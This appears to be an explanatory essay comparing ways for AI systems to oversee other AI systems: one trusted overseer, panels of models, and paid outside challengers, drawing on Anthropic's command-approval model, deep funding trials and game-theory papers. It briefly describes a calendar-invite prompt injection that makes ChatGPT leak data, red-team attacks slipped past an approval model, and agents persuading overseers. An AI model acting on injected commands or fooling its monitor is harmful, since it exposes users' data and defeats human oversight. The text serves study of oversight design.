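# Competing AI models and paid outside fault-finders as an alternative to a single trusted AI overseer

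## Why AI systems check other AI systems, and three ways to arrange the checking

AI oversight is the use of AI systems to check the work of other AI systems. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for two jobs that language models now do in place of people: scoring other models' outputs and labelling the data used to train them. A third job is approving actions. An AI agent (a program that runs commands and edits files with little supervision) proposes a step, and a second model decides whether to allow it.

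Designers of AI oversight systems disagree about who should do the checking. One approach is to build a single overseer, test it thoroughly and rely on it. Another is to divide the checking among competing models and pay outsiders to find the faults they miss.

### Why people cannot check everything

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says human supervision does not scale easily because an agent may act faster than a person can review its work, and may work outside the reviewer's expertise. Early research on the problem, under the name scalable oversight, focused mostly on expertise. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that AI systems are likely to produce more work than humans can review long before they produce work that experts can't understand. They point out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that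 AI writes 75% or more of their new code.

Software has the best records of what happens next, because most companies require a colleague to read each proposed change (a "pull request") before it joins the codebase. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. Midway through, the company's technology chief set a target of doubling output with AI. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 volume, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The share reviewed automatically by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality,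 but He, Agarwal and colleagues warn that such coarse measures miss defects and incidents.

A much larger survey at a different kind of firm, a multinational software company, found similar strain. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers in July and August 2026 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Of those who answered the question, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted authoring began, and 22% said the opposite. Most users of AI review thought it made their reviews better and faster, yet they reported no less difficulty with volume than other developers, and slightly more on one measure. Newman and colleagues suspect that heavy load drives people to the tools, so this comparison is weak evidence against AI review, but it shows that adding a model had not removed the bottleneck.

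People may also look at every item without really checking it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, traditionally asked its user to approve each risky command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. To measure how carefully people check them, the company had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for what looked like an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these seeded faults (faults planted on purpose so that there is something to find). A model Anthropic built to approve or block commands caught 89% of them. The testers' catch rate also fell with fatigue, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests, while the model's rate stayed flat.

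These numbers are why companies hand the work to a model, but they come from a company testing its own product. The testers worked in a practice environment, on code that was not theirs, and a developer clicking through requests is a poor stand-in for a professional reviewer. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The safer conclusion is that nominal human approval provides little protection when there are many requests. *READY or Not* (2026) also argues that rules mandating human oversight can give false assurance when the reviewers are in no position to check.

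### What counts as a fault, and who says so

An overseer is a person or system that checks an AI system's outputs or actions and can block or flag them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also bases its definition of human oversight on both monitoring and intervention, since someone who can only watch can't prevent anything.

A fault is an output, action or decision that should not pass. If the overseer lets a fault through, that is a missed fault; if it blocks something sound, that is a false alarm. The miss rate is the share of faulty items that pass, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the overseer blocks. When nearly everything is sound, a small false-alarm rate can still produce far more errors than a large miss rate because it applies to many more items.

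Designers can usually lower a checker's rate of false alarms by accepting more misses, or the reverse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for an earlier version of the model that approves commands. A fast filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, looks at each command first and sends whatever it flags to a slower second stage, which reasons about the case before deciding. The filter alone missed 6.6% of dangerous actions from real sessions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. With the second stage added, false alarms fell to 0.4%, but misses rose to 17%. In most of the misses that the company examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it.

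All such rates depend on a ground truth, the answer that scorers treat as correct, which takes a lot of work to establish. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) needed an estimated 200 person-hours of expert labelling to settle whether five models had given valid feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Anthropic's 17% is based on only 52 dangerous actions, because each had to occur in a real session and then be seen by someone who recognised it.

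A challenger is an outside party who reports a fault that the overseer let through. In daily operation nobody knows the ground truth for most items, so when a dispute arises, an adjudicator, such as a human jury, decides whether the reported fault is real. The adjudicator can also be wrong, so a confirmed report does not prove that the fault is real. Challengers usually earn a reward, called a bounty, for a confirmed report. Some schemes also ask for a deposit, which the challenger forfeits if the adjudicator rejects the report.

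### Three arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, every item goes to one overseer, either a single model or a pipeline under one operator's control, whose verdict is final. Claude Code's approval model works this way. So does the automated Claude reviewer that Anthropic runs on all proposed changes to its code, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. The operator can concentrate its testing on one system and knows exactly what that system receives. In the two-stage design, for instance, Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the overseer so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve a bad command. However, if the overseer misses a problem, there is no other reviewer to catch it.

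In a panel, several models judge the same item and a fixed rule combines their verdicts. *RoPoLL* (2026) formally defines such a jury as a set of judges that share the same instructions but run on different underlying models, together with a function that combines their scores into one. A panel is meant to let one model catch a fault that another misses. It is less effective the more the models' errors are correlated, meaning that they err on the same items more often than they would by chance.

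The choice of rule matters a good deal. Under majority voting, more than half of the judges must object before the panel blocks an item. At the other extreme a single objection is enough. Jain and colleagues tried different thresholds with 14 models as judges of the feedback on student programs. Individually, most of the models accepted at least 96% of valid feedback but rejected less than a quarter of the invalid feedback. Majority voting did no better, rejecting 19.2% of it. When four objections out of 14 sufficed, the panel rejected 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. That is an improvement, but more than two-thirds of the faults still passed, and the researchers needed human labels to discover that four was the right number. (The models date from 2025 or earlier.)

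*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested a panel that acts on a single objection. Its three judges decided whether a body of evidence supported a claim, refuted it or conflicted with itself. Under a majority vote, the panel recognised 77% of the conflicting cases. When one verdict of "conflicting" was enough to decide the matter, it recognised 89%, but its accuracy on the remaining cases, where the evidence did point one way, fell from 78% to 67%. Such a panel therefore misses fewer faults but raises more false alarms, much as a cautious single overseer does.

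Open challenge begins after an overseer has let something through. The operator publishes the overseer's decisions, or gives outsiders access to them, and offers a bounty for finding faults. A challenger who believes a decision is faulty files a report, with a deposit if the scheme requires one. The adjudicator examines the report and either rejects it or confirms the fault, in which case the operator pays the bounty and corrects the decision. Nobody has to appoint the challengers in advance, and they can look wherever they expect to find faults, using any models or methods they like.

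This arrangement has two limits because challengers act only after the overseer has passed a decision. It helps most when the operator can undo the decision or the same fault would otherwise recur, and less with a one-off, irreversible error such as deleting a database. It also does not correct false alarms, because challengers do not review decisions the overseer blocked. An operator that wants to release wrongly blocked decisions needs a separate appeals process.

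### Several models and paid outsiders are separate ideas

Advocates of competition often present these measures together. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, has proposed a scheme that combines an open market of models with paid challengers. But a company can use either measure alone, by running a panel of five models from five developers without letting outsiders examine it, or by keeping one overseer and inviting outsiders to attack it.

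Anthropic did something close to the latter. For two weeks Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and tried to get them past the single approval model. Apollo shared a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the model. Apollo then tested it again with both the shared attacks and others that Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. This was not an open challenge, because Anthropic chose the fault-finder. It describes an engagement for a fixed period and mentions no bounty per fault. The exercise still shows that outside fault-finding can improve a single overseer without adding a second one.

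The two ideas can also fail independently. If all available models share the same blind spots, a panel adds little, but a human specialist with a good reason to look may still find what the models missed. If bounties attract mostly worthless reports, open challenge fails because the adjudicator can't handle them all, but a panel can still catch faults as before. Evidence for one idea should therefore not count as evidence for the other.

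### Whom a reward acts on

A bounty, paid to an outside person or firm, can persuade a specialist to spend a week on a system that would otherwise get no attention, and requiring a deposit can discourage careless reports. Many challengers will use AI models for the search. A trained model does not search harder when its operator stands to earn more, but the bounty still motivates whoever chooses the model and pays to run it.

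The developer of a model responds to different rewards, chiefly sales, fees and reputation. If customers move to whichever overseer misses the fewest faults, developers have a reason to build better overseers. This response is slower because it arrives with the next version, and it depends on customers knowing which overseer is better. If they cannot tell, a developer may gain more from an overseer that rarely interrupts anyone than from one that catches more faults.

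A reward affects the model itself only through training. Someone has to turn verdicts into a training signal that makes the model more likely to produce the judgments that earned approval. One version of this is already common. Goel and colleagues describe using models to annotate training data for other models because human annotation is slow and expensive. This kind of reward involves no money, and the signal is only as good as whoever supplied the verdicts. A model trained on an adjudicator's rulings learns to satisfy the adjudicator, even where the adjudicator is mistaken.

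Anyone arguing for competition needs to specify whether they are claiming that bounties will attract capable fault-finders or that competition will make the overseers themselves better. The first claim is about people and firms who could spend their time on other work. The second is about developers or the training process, and a well-funded bounty scheme could exist for years without affecting either.

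### A case of 10,000 decisions a month

A worked example makes the arrangements easier to compare. Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 decisions a month, of which 100 are faulty and 9,900 are sound. One overseer checks them all, missing 10% of the faulty decisions and wrongly blocking 5% of the sound ones. People have time to review 100 disputed cases a month. These figures are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic.

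| | Overseer lets through | Overseer blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty decisions | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Sound decisions | 9,405 | 495 | 9,900 |
| Total | 9,415 | 585 | 10,000 |

The overseer catches nine in ten faults, but about 85% of the decisions it blocks are sound. If the human reviewers spent their whole month checking a random 100 of the 585 blocked decisions, they would release about 85 sound ones and leave about 410 other sound decisions blocked.

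Ten missed faults lie among the 9,415 decisions that passed, so a random sample of 100 would contain one only about once every nine months. Reviewers therefore need someone to direct them to the right cases, which is what challengers are paid to do. If challengers found all ten faults, the reviewers could handle those reports along with 90 mistaken ones, provided they did nothing else. With more than nine mistaken reports for every correct one, they could not keep up.

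Actual overseers can differ widely from the assumed one. At the rates Anthropic measured for its fast filter alone, an overseer would miss about 7 faults and block about 840 sound decisions. With both stages, it would miss 17 faults but block only 40 sound decisions. An overseer that performed like the typical judge in the study of student feedback would miss more than 75 of the 100 faults. The assumed miss rate of 10% is therefore plausible for plainly dangerous commands but optimistic for work in which many different answers can be right.

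## The case for an open market of models with paid challengers

### The September 2025 exchange

In September 2025 Eito Miyamura, a co-founder of EdisonWatch, demonstrated a way to make ChatGPT leak private data. The attacker sends a calendar invite containing hidden commands, and needs only the victim's email address (The Daily Hodl, 2025). ChatGPT reads the calendar through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that connects language models to outside tools and data. A language model receives its user's instructions and the documents it reads as one body of text, so it can follow a sentence in a document as if it came from the user.

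Buterin replied on 13 September that this is why "naive 'AI governance'" is a bad idea. Cointelegraph's *Buterin says AI run crypto governance a bad idea due to jailbreaks* reproduces the post, in which he predicted that if an AI hands out funding, people will put a jailbreak (text that gets a model to break its rules) and a demand for all the money wherever they can. He proposed instead an open market in which anyone can contribute a model, anyone can trigger a spot check, and a human jury evaluates the case. He calls the general approach info finance, a term from a November 2024 essay. It means starting with a fact that someone wants to know, then designing a market to elicit it from the participants.

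Funding is especially open to this attack because the applicants, who all want the money, write much of what the model reads. An overseer faces a similar risk when it reads text written by the agent it is checking. If one model decides everything, an attacker can keep trying new wordings, and one that works will probably keep working until the operator fixes the model. In Buterin's market, the attacker can't be sure which models will count, and whoever runs a model that is fooled stands to lose money when the jury disagrees with it. A wording that fools most of the models would still succeed unless the jury happened to examine that case or someone pointed it out.

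### A simple rule with AIs as the players

Buterin had already worked out the design in a February 2025 essay, *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel*. People supply a small amount of careful judgement, and AI systems apply it to far more decisions than people could consider. He wants AI involved because human attention is scarce. In another post, reported in Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance*, he calls limited attention the core weakness of democratic systems and of online organisations that govern themselves by vote. In the same post, he calls a future in which "AI becomes the government" dystopian.

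The essay objects to a single AI on grounds of neutrality as well as jailbreaks. Buterin wants long-lasting institutions to be neutral in a way that outsiders can confirm, and he gives four tests. The designers should not write particular people or outcomes into the mechanism. Its code should be open, and anyone should be able to verify that it ran as written. It should also be simple and rarely change.

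He says a language model fails all four. Training gives it preferences about people and outcomes that nobody wrote down. Publishing its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, does not reveal why it decides as it does. The model is far more complicated than a rulebook, and the field moves so fast that its operator will want to replace it every few months.

The last failure matters most for oversight, because whoever upgrades a single AI overseer is in charge. Suppose an organisation's charter gives one model the final say over which actions to allow. Within months there is a better model, and attackers have learned how to fool the old one. Somebody then has to choose the successor, write its instructions and decide when to switch. That person can change how thousands of future cases come out without amending the charter, while the members may still believe that the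 model is in charge.

Buterin instead proposes keeping the rule simple and fixed, with AIs as the players. Markets already work roughly this way, since property law is fairly simple and changes slowly while traders do the difficult thinking. A player can be one model, a group of models or a person working with them, and the same rule applies to all of them. When a better model appears, its owner can enter it without asking permission.

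An open market of models works only if checking an answer is easier than producing one. A sudoku is the standard example, since it can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. If the same is true of the questions an institution faces, the market can produce the answers and a small human jury can check them. Much of the dispute over Buterin's proposal is about whether it is true of those questions.

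### Distilled human judgement, step by step

The essay's main design is distilled human judgement. *Distilled human judgment reifying AI alignment*, a post by the head of the Ethereum Foundation's work on AI and public goods, explains it with the example of a teacher who has 1,000 assignments to grade and finishes only 100. Many AI models grade all 1,000. The teacher's 100 grades then determine which model did best, and that model's grades are used for the whole class.

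Buterin's version works on a much larger scale. There might be a million questions, such as how much credit each of a million contributors deserves for a shared project. A jury answers about 100 of them, as carefully as it likes. Anyone may submit a list of answers to all million, produced by any method. The organisers then look for the weighted combination of lists that best fits the jury's answers. That combination supplies the final answers to all the questions, and its weights determine how much each submitter earns.

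Jurors find it hard to say what percentage of the total credit one project deserves, so the jury can compare two projects at a time. It might say that project B deserves four times as much credit as project A. If a list gives B only twice as much, its penalty on that question is the squared difference of the logarithms:

(ln 2 − ln 4)² ≈ 0.48

Because the penalty uses logarithms, it depends on the factor by which a list is wrong. A list that gives B eight times A's credit is also off by a factor of two, so its penalty is also 0.48. A list that reverses the order and gives A twice as much as B is off by a factor of eight, so its penalty is about 4.3.

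Combining lists can help because their errors may offset one another. In the invented example below, the remaining credit goes to projects other than A and B.

| | Credit to A | Credit to B | B's credit as a multiple of A's | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First list | 10% | 20% | 2 | 0.48 |
| Second list | 5% | 30% | 6 | 0.16 |
| One-third of the first plus two-thirds of the second | 6.7% | 26.7% | 4 | 0 |

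Neither list matches the jury, but the mixture matches it exactly, and the second submitter would earn twice as much as the first. With many questions the fit is never perfect, so the organisers choose the weights that give the smallest total penalty. In Buterin's toy run, the best combination was 0.199 of Claude's list plus 0.801 of DeepSeek's. This illustrates the method but is not evidence that mixtures are more accurate, because a best-fitting mixture can never do worse than the best single list on the answers used to fit it. Giving one list all the weight is always an option. Mixtures need to be tested on questions the jury has not yet answered.

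Paying by weight also guards against duplicate submissions. If someone enters DeepSeek's list under ten names, the ten copies share the 0.801 that one copy would have received. No one gains by duplicating their own list, but someone who copied a rival's list could still take part of the rival's share, so entries need to stay sealed until the deadline. Near-copies are harder to deal with, because if someone submits hundreds of slightly different lists, there is a good chance that one of them fits 100 jury answers by luck.

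The design pays challengers through a flagging rule. Anyone may flag an answer, earning a reward if the jury agrees that it is wrong and paying a penalty if not. The required size of each depends on how often flaggers are right. The jury needs help choosing what to check even more than the reviewers of 10,000 monthly decisions did, because a sample of 100 questions out of a million has only a one in 10,000 chance of including any particular bad answer. Submitters who know that anyone can call for a check also have less reason to hide self-serving answers among the questions that the jury does not sample.

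The same rule could govern AI oversight. Each question would be whether to allow an action proposed by an AI agent, each list would hold one model's answers, and the jury would rule on a sample of the questions plus any that challengers flagged. The main difference is that the jury can take months in a funding round, whereas an agent needs its answer at once, so the organisers would have to set the weights from past cases and apply them to new ones.

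### What the first deep funding trial produced

Buterin's idea has been tried in practice as deep funding, which applies distilled human judgement to the open-source software that Ethereum depends on. The organisers draw a graph linking projects to the code they rely on, and credit passes from each project to that code. Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta illustrate this in *Deep Funding* with the ideas behind Ethereum. The cypherpunk movement keeps 40% of its credit and passes the other 60% to whatever influenced it. Swiss direct democracy receives 5% of that 60%, which is 3% of the movement's credit.

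The contest page, *SCALING HIGH QUALITY*, offered $170,000 to software projects, divided according to the winning models' weights, and $50,000 for the models and for sharing what entrants had learned. Human jurors compared pairs of code repositories and said which had been more valuable to Ethereum and by what multiple. Entrants then predicted the weights of 45 repositories. The organisers' later update, *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, reports 30 entries and about 700 jury comparisons. Drips' *Ethereum Deep Funding*, where donors can fund the winning allocation, lists 629 comparisons from about 40 jurors. The organisers say they published 628 and kept more in reserve.

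The jury's answers were a noisy target. kronosapiens (2025), in *deepfunding jury analysis*, examined 611 early judgements by 51 jurors. Two jurors who saw the same pair of general-purpose software packages, which vary widely in importance, chose the same winner 89% of the time. For Ethereum's core projects, they agreed 63% of the time, or on about 38 of 60 pairs, compared with about 30 expected by chance. If every juror decides independently and has the same chance of picking the better project, 63% agreement implies that this chance is about three-quarters. Even a perfect list would then differ from any given juror's choices on about a quarter of such pairs.

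The most successful entry was a panel of AI models. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, David Gasquez describes giving nine language models, including GPT-5, Claude, Qwen and Mistral, tools to search the web and inspect code. The models made 612 comparisons, which he converted into weights with the same formula the organisers used for the jurors. The entry held first place on the public leaderboard for most of the contest without using any jury data. Drips lists it as the winning model whose weights set the final split.

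That supports Buterin's claim that an open contest can find a good method nobody planned for. It is weaker evidence that the contest needed sophisticated models. Gasquez found that choosing the 45 weights that best fitted the published jury answers would have earned a place in the top three. His attempt to predict the weights from measures such as a repository's popularity and number of contributors did poorly, which he attributed to having so little data. He also found that removing one juror's 17 comparisons changed the jury's weights by 34% on average, while removing the next most influential juror changed them by about 5%. Small differences between entrants' scores may therefore reflect the make-up of the jury as much as the quality of the models.

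The contest drew complaints, partly because the organisers had asked for them. The opening post of the same forum thread set aside $20,000 for people who improved the contest's design. A team writing from Bhutan had found the contest five hours before it closed. The team fitted a basic model to the jury answers, including test answers that were public by then, and went straight to the top of the leaderboard. It also found that the organisers had not followed their own rules for dividing the jury data. Under the rules, each juror's judgements were to be split equally among the training set, the public test and the private test, but one juror had eight judgements in training and two in the test. The team objected that an uneven split can change who wins and that nobody outside could see how the organisers had made it, though it did not allege manipulation.

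Other entrants tuned their lists to the public leaderboard. One, who used a graph neural network (a model that learns from the links between items), provisionally placed in the top ten but then scored no points on the hidden test. Another group, Omniacs, admitted to overfitting and creating dummy accounts. The judges still awarded its write-up one of five $2,000 prizes, and one judge said it offered useful lessons for future contests.

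The trial left out Buterin's guard against duplicates. It ranked entries separately and paid the best ones, whereas his design pays each list according to its weight in a combination of lists. Yeung and colleagues explain that the contest format gave builders a reason to submit several models and collect the prize for whichever turned out to be accurate.

### From a contest to a betting market

To fix this, the organisers moved to a prediction market. Each project has a token that eventually pays out according to the weight the jury gives the project. Traders buy a token if they think its price is too low and sell if they think it is too high. The prices then serve as the weights, so projects the jury never examines can also get funding. Yeung and colleagues compare the traders to students who have to study everything because they don't know what will be on the exam.

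The market is meant to let honest traders profit from attempts to manipulate it. In the organisers' example, a project wants to keep all its funding and pass none to the software it depends on. It buys tokens that pay according to its originality, the share of credit it should keep, until the price reaches 100 cents. The jury then puts its originality at 80%, so each token pays 80 cents. The project loses up to 20 cents a token, and traders who bet against it at low prices make the profit.

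Outsiders can also pay to have the jury evaluate a weight they think is wrong, which is the closest thing in deep funding to a paid challenge. Yeung and colleagues see this mainly as a deterrent and expect it to be used rarely. They also point out that traders who can foresee a jury's bias will price it in, because the tokens pay out according to the jury's judgments. They propose hiding the jurors' identities until trading ends, which helps against individual jurors' biases but much less against biases that most experts share.

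The organisers ran a market alongside the first contest. Traders put more than $10,000 behind their predictions. Of ten model builders who received a subsidy to trade, five made a profit and three a small loss. The organisers also supplied about $44,000 so that there was always someone to trade with, and recovered about $38,000. They treat the $6,000 loss as the cost of the information. These results show that people will bet on a jury's opinion if someone subsidises them, but not that the market produced better weights than the jury's comparisons would have produced directly. Gasquez lists that question among the project's open problems in notes also titled *Deep Funding*.

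A larger round followed on Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software, with $350,000 to divide among 98 repositories and their dependencies. The organisers used the first trial's winning model to select eligible new projects, apart from some manual exclusions, and to set the market's starting prices. By the time of their progress report, they had about 500 evaluations from 50 people, but model builders had traded only $1,500. A project that raised its weight by one percentage point would gain $3,500 before passing any on to its dependencies, more than twice the total traded. The claim that manipulators will lose money depends on having enough traders to bet against them, and at that stage there were very few.

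Entrants in this round again struggled to match the jury. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, one builder reports that the obvious measure of a project's importance, how much other software depends on it, correlated slightly negatively with the jury's weights (−0.13). The jury gave the highest weights to Ethereum's main programs and technical specifications, which few other projects build on. In the builder's own tests, the best model had a total absolute error of 0.477, which means about 24% of the money would have to move between projects to match the jury's weights.

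### The human signal

Buterin accepts that his market can't create trust by itself. Trust has to start from a signal people already have reason to believe, and he thinks this signal should come from humans. If the human jury is careless or captured, the competition selects the models that best imitate it.

In practice, jurors were the scarcest part of the system. Allan Niemerg's *Lessons from Building Verdict* describes rebuilding the jurors' voting tool and launching it publicly with a repost from Buterin. After about three months, roughly 20 people had completed the full process, and most of the useful data came from personal requests. Niemerg concluded that the main obstacle was motivation. The round paid its evaluators nothing, although the design offers rewards to model builders and flaggers.

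His tool also made the jurors' judgments less independent. Beside each pair of projects, it showed an AI's suggestion of which one was more valuable and by how much. Niemerg had based these suggestions on weights by Gasquez, whose entry had won the first trial, and had told the AI to depart from them less than 10% of the time. Jurors could disagree and said they found the help valuable. But the jury exists to judge the models, and a juror who relies on the suggestion partly repeats a past contestant's answer, which then counts as a new human opinion. Future entries that resemble Gasquez's would then score better than they should.

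Anyone with an Ethereum name could evaluate projects, but a committee of three, one of whom was also running the round, selected the judgements that would settle the market, keeping those with strong written reasons. The organisers acknowledge that the committee has significant power and asked for suggestions on how to design it. Whoever chooses the formula that turns comparisons into weights also has some control over the rewards. Gasquez notes that different formulas produce very different rewards, and that the one used in the pilot gave a single repository 30% of the weight, which jurors thought unreasonable.

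So deep funding kept the person in charge of upgrades but moved some of that person's power to whoever selects the jury and the formula. A more modest version of Buterin's argument still holds, because this power is easier to inspect. Anyone with the published comparisons can recompute the weights under a different formula and see who gains, which nobody can do for a decision to replace one language model with another.

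His other caveat is that entrants will polish their submissions to please whoever scores them. The first contest required a written explanation from anyone who wanted a prize, and a committee judged these mainly on insight. The entry by duemelin opens with "Of course. Here is a complete guide", apparently a chatbot's reply pasted in whole, and presents a standard statistical method as a "first-principles approach". One judge called another entry "very LLM-y". These were easy to spot, but a judge with hundreds of polished explanations to read may reward the polish. Scoring lists by formula avoids that problem for the numbers, but not for arguments that people have to read, including a challenger's argument that an answer is wrong.

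According to Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik backs Gitcoin Deep Funding after GG23 challenge win*, Buterin has since praised deep funding for rewarding merit and for using AI while keeping people in control. But he thinks it belongs to a "stable era", because it needs a large community to agree to put its money through one mechanism, and he doesn't think crypto governance can do that now.

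## The case that competition can replace trust in any one model

In Buterin's market, people learn which models to rely on by comparing the models' judgments with a human jury's. Economists have studied another possibility, in which someone can learn the truth from several biased advisers because their interests conflict. If this works for AI models, a user could be well served even when no single model deserves trust.

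### What a single biased adviser reveals

The theory builds on Bayesian persuasion, which the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011. A sender has information that a receiver needs. Before seeing the facts of a case, the sender commits to a rule for choosing its messages, and the receiver knows the rule. The sender can't break the rule but can make it as vague as suits its interests. This setup fits AI models reasonably well, because a developer fixes a model's weights before releasing it and users can then learn how it behaves.

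Suppose a user must approve or block 100 items, 30 of them sound and 70 faulty. She consults an overseer whose developer wants as many approvals as possible. The developer does best with an overseer that recommends approving all 30 sound items and 30 of the faulty ones. Since half of the recommended items are sound, she would be right equally often by approving them all or blocking them all, and the theory assumes she approves them. She blocks the other 40, which are all faulty. She therefore makes 70 correct decisions, as many as if she had ignored the overseer and blocked everything.

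In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) study this problem with a user who guesses a series of yes-or-no facts and a sender who wants her to guess "yes" as often as possible. If the facts are statistically independent, she does no better than she would alone. If they are correlated, the sender may have to reveal something useful, but the user's score never exceeds 1.5 times what she would get alone. The largest gain in the examples they construct is about 26%.

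### Several advisers with different aims

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, ask what changes when the user can consult several models. Each provider decides how its model will converse. The user learns how all the models behave, talks to them and chooses an action. The right action depends on a fact that the models have information about and she doesn't. The providers care which action she chooses, but for their own reasons. The researchers study the Nash equilibria of this game, the situations in which no provider could do better by changing its model while the others keep theirs.

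Their main assumption is about the market as a whole. Let u(a, y) be the value to the user of action a when the true state of the world is y, and let U₁ to Uₖ be the values that the k providers place on the same outcome. There must be weights w₁ to wₖ, none negative and adding up to one, and a constant c, such that for every action and every state:

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

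In words, some weighted average of the providers' values, shifted by a fixed amount if necessary, is always within ε of the user's values. The possible weighted averages form the convex hull of the providers' values, which for three providers can be pictured as a triangle with one provider at each corner. The user's values must lie in or near the triangle but can be far from every corner.

Nobody has to find the weights, as they would in distilled human judgement, because the weights appear only in the proof. The models all have the same information, so the theory is about differences in what providers want. It doesn't help with a fault that none of the models can detect.

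### Two drug companies and a doctor

Collina and colleagues illustrate the condition with a doctor who consults medical models sponsored by drug companies. The numbers here are invented. Six in ten patients do better on drug A and the rest on drug B, but only the models can tell which drug is better for a given patient. The better drug is worth 6 points to a patient and the other drug 4. Company 1 makes drug A and gains an extra 3 points whenever the doctor prescribes it. Company 2, a rival, loses 3 points whenever the doctor prescribes A.

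| Value to | Patient suited to A, given A | Patient suited to A, given B | Patient suited to B, given A | Patient suited to B, given B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Company 1 | 9 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| Company 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Average of the two companies | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

Company 1 wants every patient to get A, and company 2 wants every patient to get B. Neither company is a trustworthy adviser, but the average of their values exactly matches the patient's.

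Suppose neither model gives any useful information. The doctor prescribes A to everyone, since it suits most people, and patients average 5.2 points. Company 2 averages only 2.2. If Company 2 made its model truthful, patients suited to B would get B and the company would average 4.2, so it has a reason to do so.

The same argument rules out every other equilibrium in which the doctor is poorly informed. The companies' points always add up to twice the patient's. When the doctor knows the truth, patients average 6 points, so the companies average 12 in total. If patients average less than 6, the companies total less than 12, so at least one of them would gain by telling the truth.

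Now suppose that both companies each gain 3 points when the doctor prescribes drug A. Each averages 8.2 points if every patient gets A but 7.8 if the doctor knows the truth, so neither has any reason to reveal it, and patients stay at 5.2. With weights adding up to one, the smallest possible ε is now 1.5 points. Collina and colleagues' theorem guarantees the user a result within 2ε, or 3 points, of their best. That guarantee is worthless here, because even the worst possible prescribing would give patients 4 points. Its usefulness therefore depends heavily on how many biases real models share.

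The theorem also assumes that each provider acts alone. Suppose company 1's stake in A is 9 points and company 2 still loses 3. Weighting company 1 at one-quarter and company 2 at three-quarters still reproduces the patient's values, so the condition holds. But if the truth about a patient suited to B were hidden, company 1 would gain seven points and company 2 would lose five. Company 1 could pay company 2 six points to keep quiet, and both would come out ahead. Yachbes and Tardos recount that, in earlier work on persuasion, Gentzkow and Kamenica found conditions under which competing senders reveal at least as much as colluding ones, but this result does not establish that senders will compete.

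### Three guarantees and what they ask of the user

Collina and colleagues prove three results, all of which need the weighted-average condition. In one, a highly capable user who consults every model does almost as well in any equilibrium as she would with a single perfectly aligned model, losing at most 2ε. This result assumes that an aligned model could lead her to the best action, which it could if it were able to tell her everything it knew. It also assumes that she understands how each model behaves, asks the right questions and draws the correct conclusions from the answers.

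Another result applies to a user who doesn't plan her questions. After each message she honestly states how good she thinks each action is, and at the end she chooses partly at random, with better actions more likely. An aligned model then only has to bring her estimates close to the truth. But the result requires her information and the models' to be substitutes, meaning roughly that having one makes the other less useful. Two blurred copies of the same photograph are substitutes, but two halves of a password aren't, because having one half makes the other more useful.

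The proof also requires very long conversations. With two possible actions, the formula gives about 600 trillion rounds to bring her estimates within 0.1 of the truth, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 99% probability. Actual conversations might reach that accuracy much sooner, but the bound gives no useful guarantee for conversations of ordinary length.

In the remaining result, which is the most practical, the user tests every model and then uses only the one that serves her best. She again loses at most 2ε compared with a perfectly aligned model, with no assumptions about how her information relates to the models'. If she were doing worse, at least one provider would gain by offering her an aligned model and winning her business.

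This looks much like a company awarding a contract after a trial. Once the user has chosen a model, she has a single overseer, and rivals matter only because she could have chosen them. The result supports competition between developers more than running a panel. It also assumes that the provider can't change the model after the trial, and that the user can measure how well each model would serve her on the cases she will face. An operator would need reliable ground truth to measure this.

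The theorem assumes a user who rewards whatever actually leads her to better decisions. Competition can do harm when users judge models by something else. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports that optimising language models to win over audiences, who rewarded whatever they found appealing, made the models more misaligned in settings such as advertising, elections and social media, even under explicit instructions to be truthful.

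In all three results, the user decides for herself, without a referee, and all three assume that the providers have reached an equilibrium. That is a strong assumption. Yachbes and Tardos cite work by Hossain and colleagues showing that even finding one sender's best response to the others is computationally intractable in general. Collina and colleagues acknowledge the problem and want protocols that don't require implausible amounts of computation.

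### Different biases are not enough

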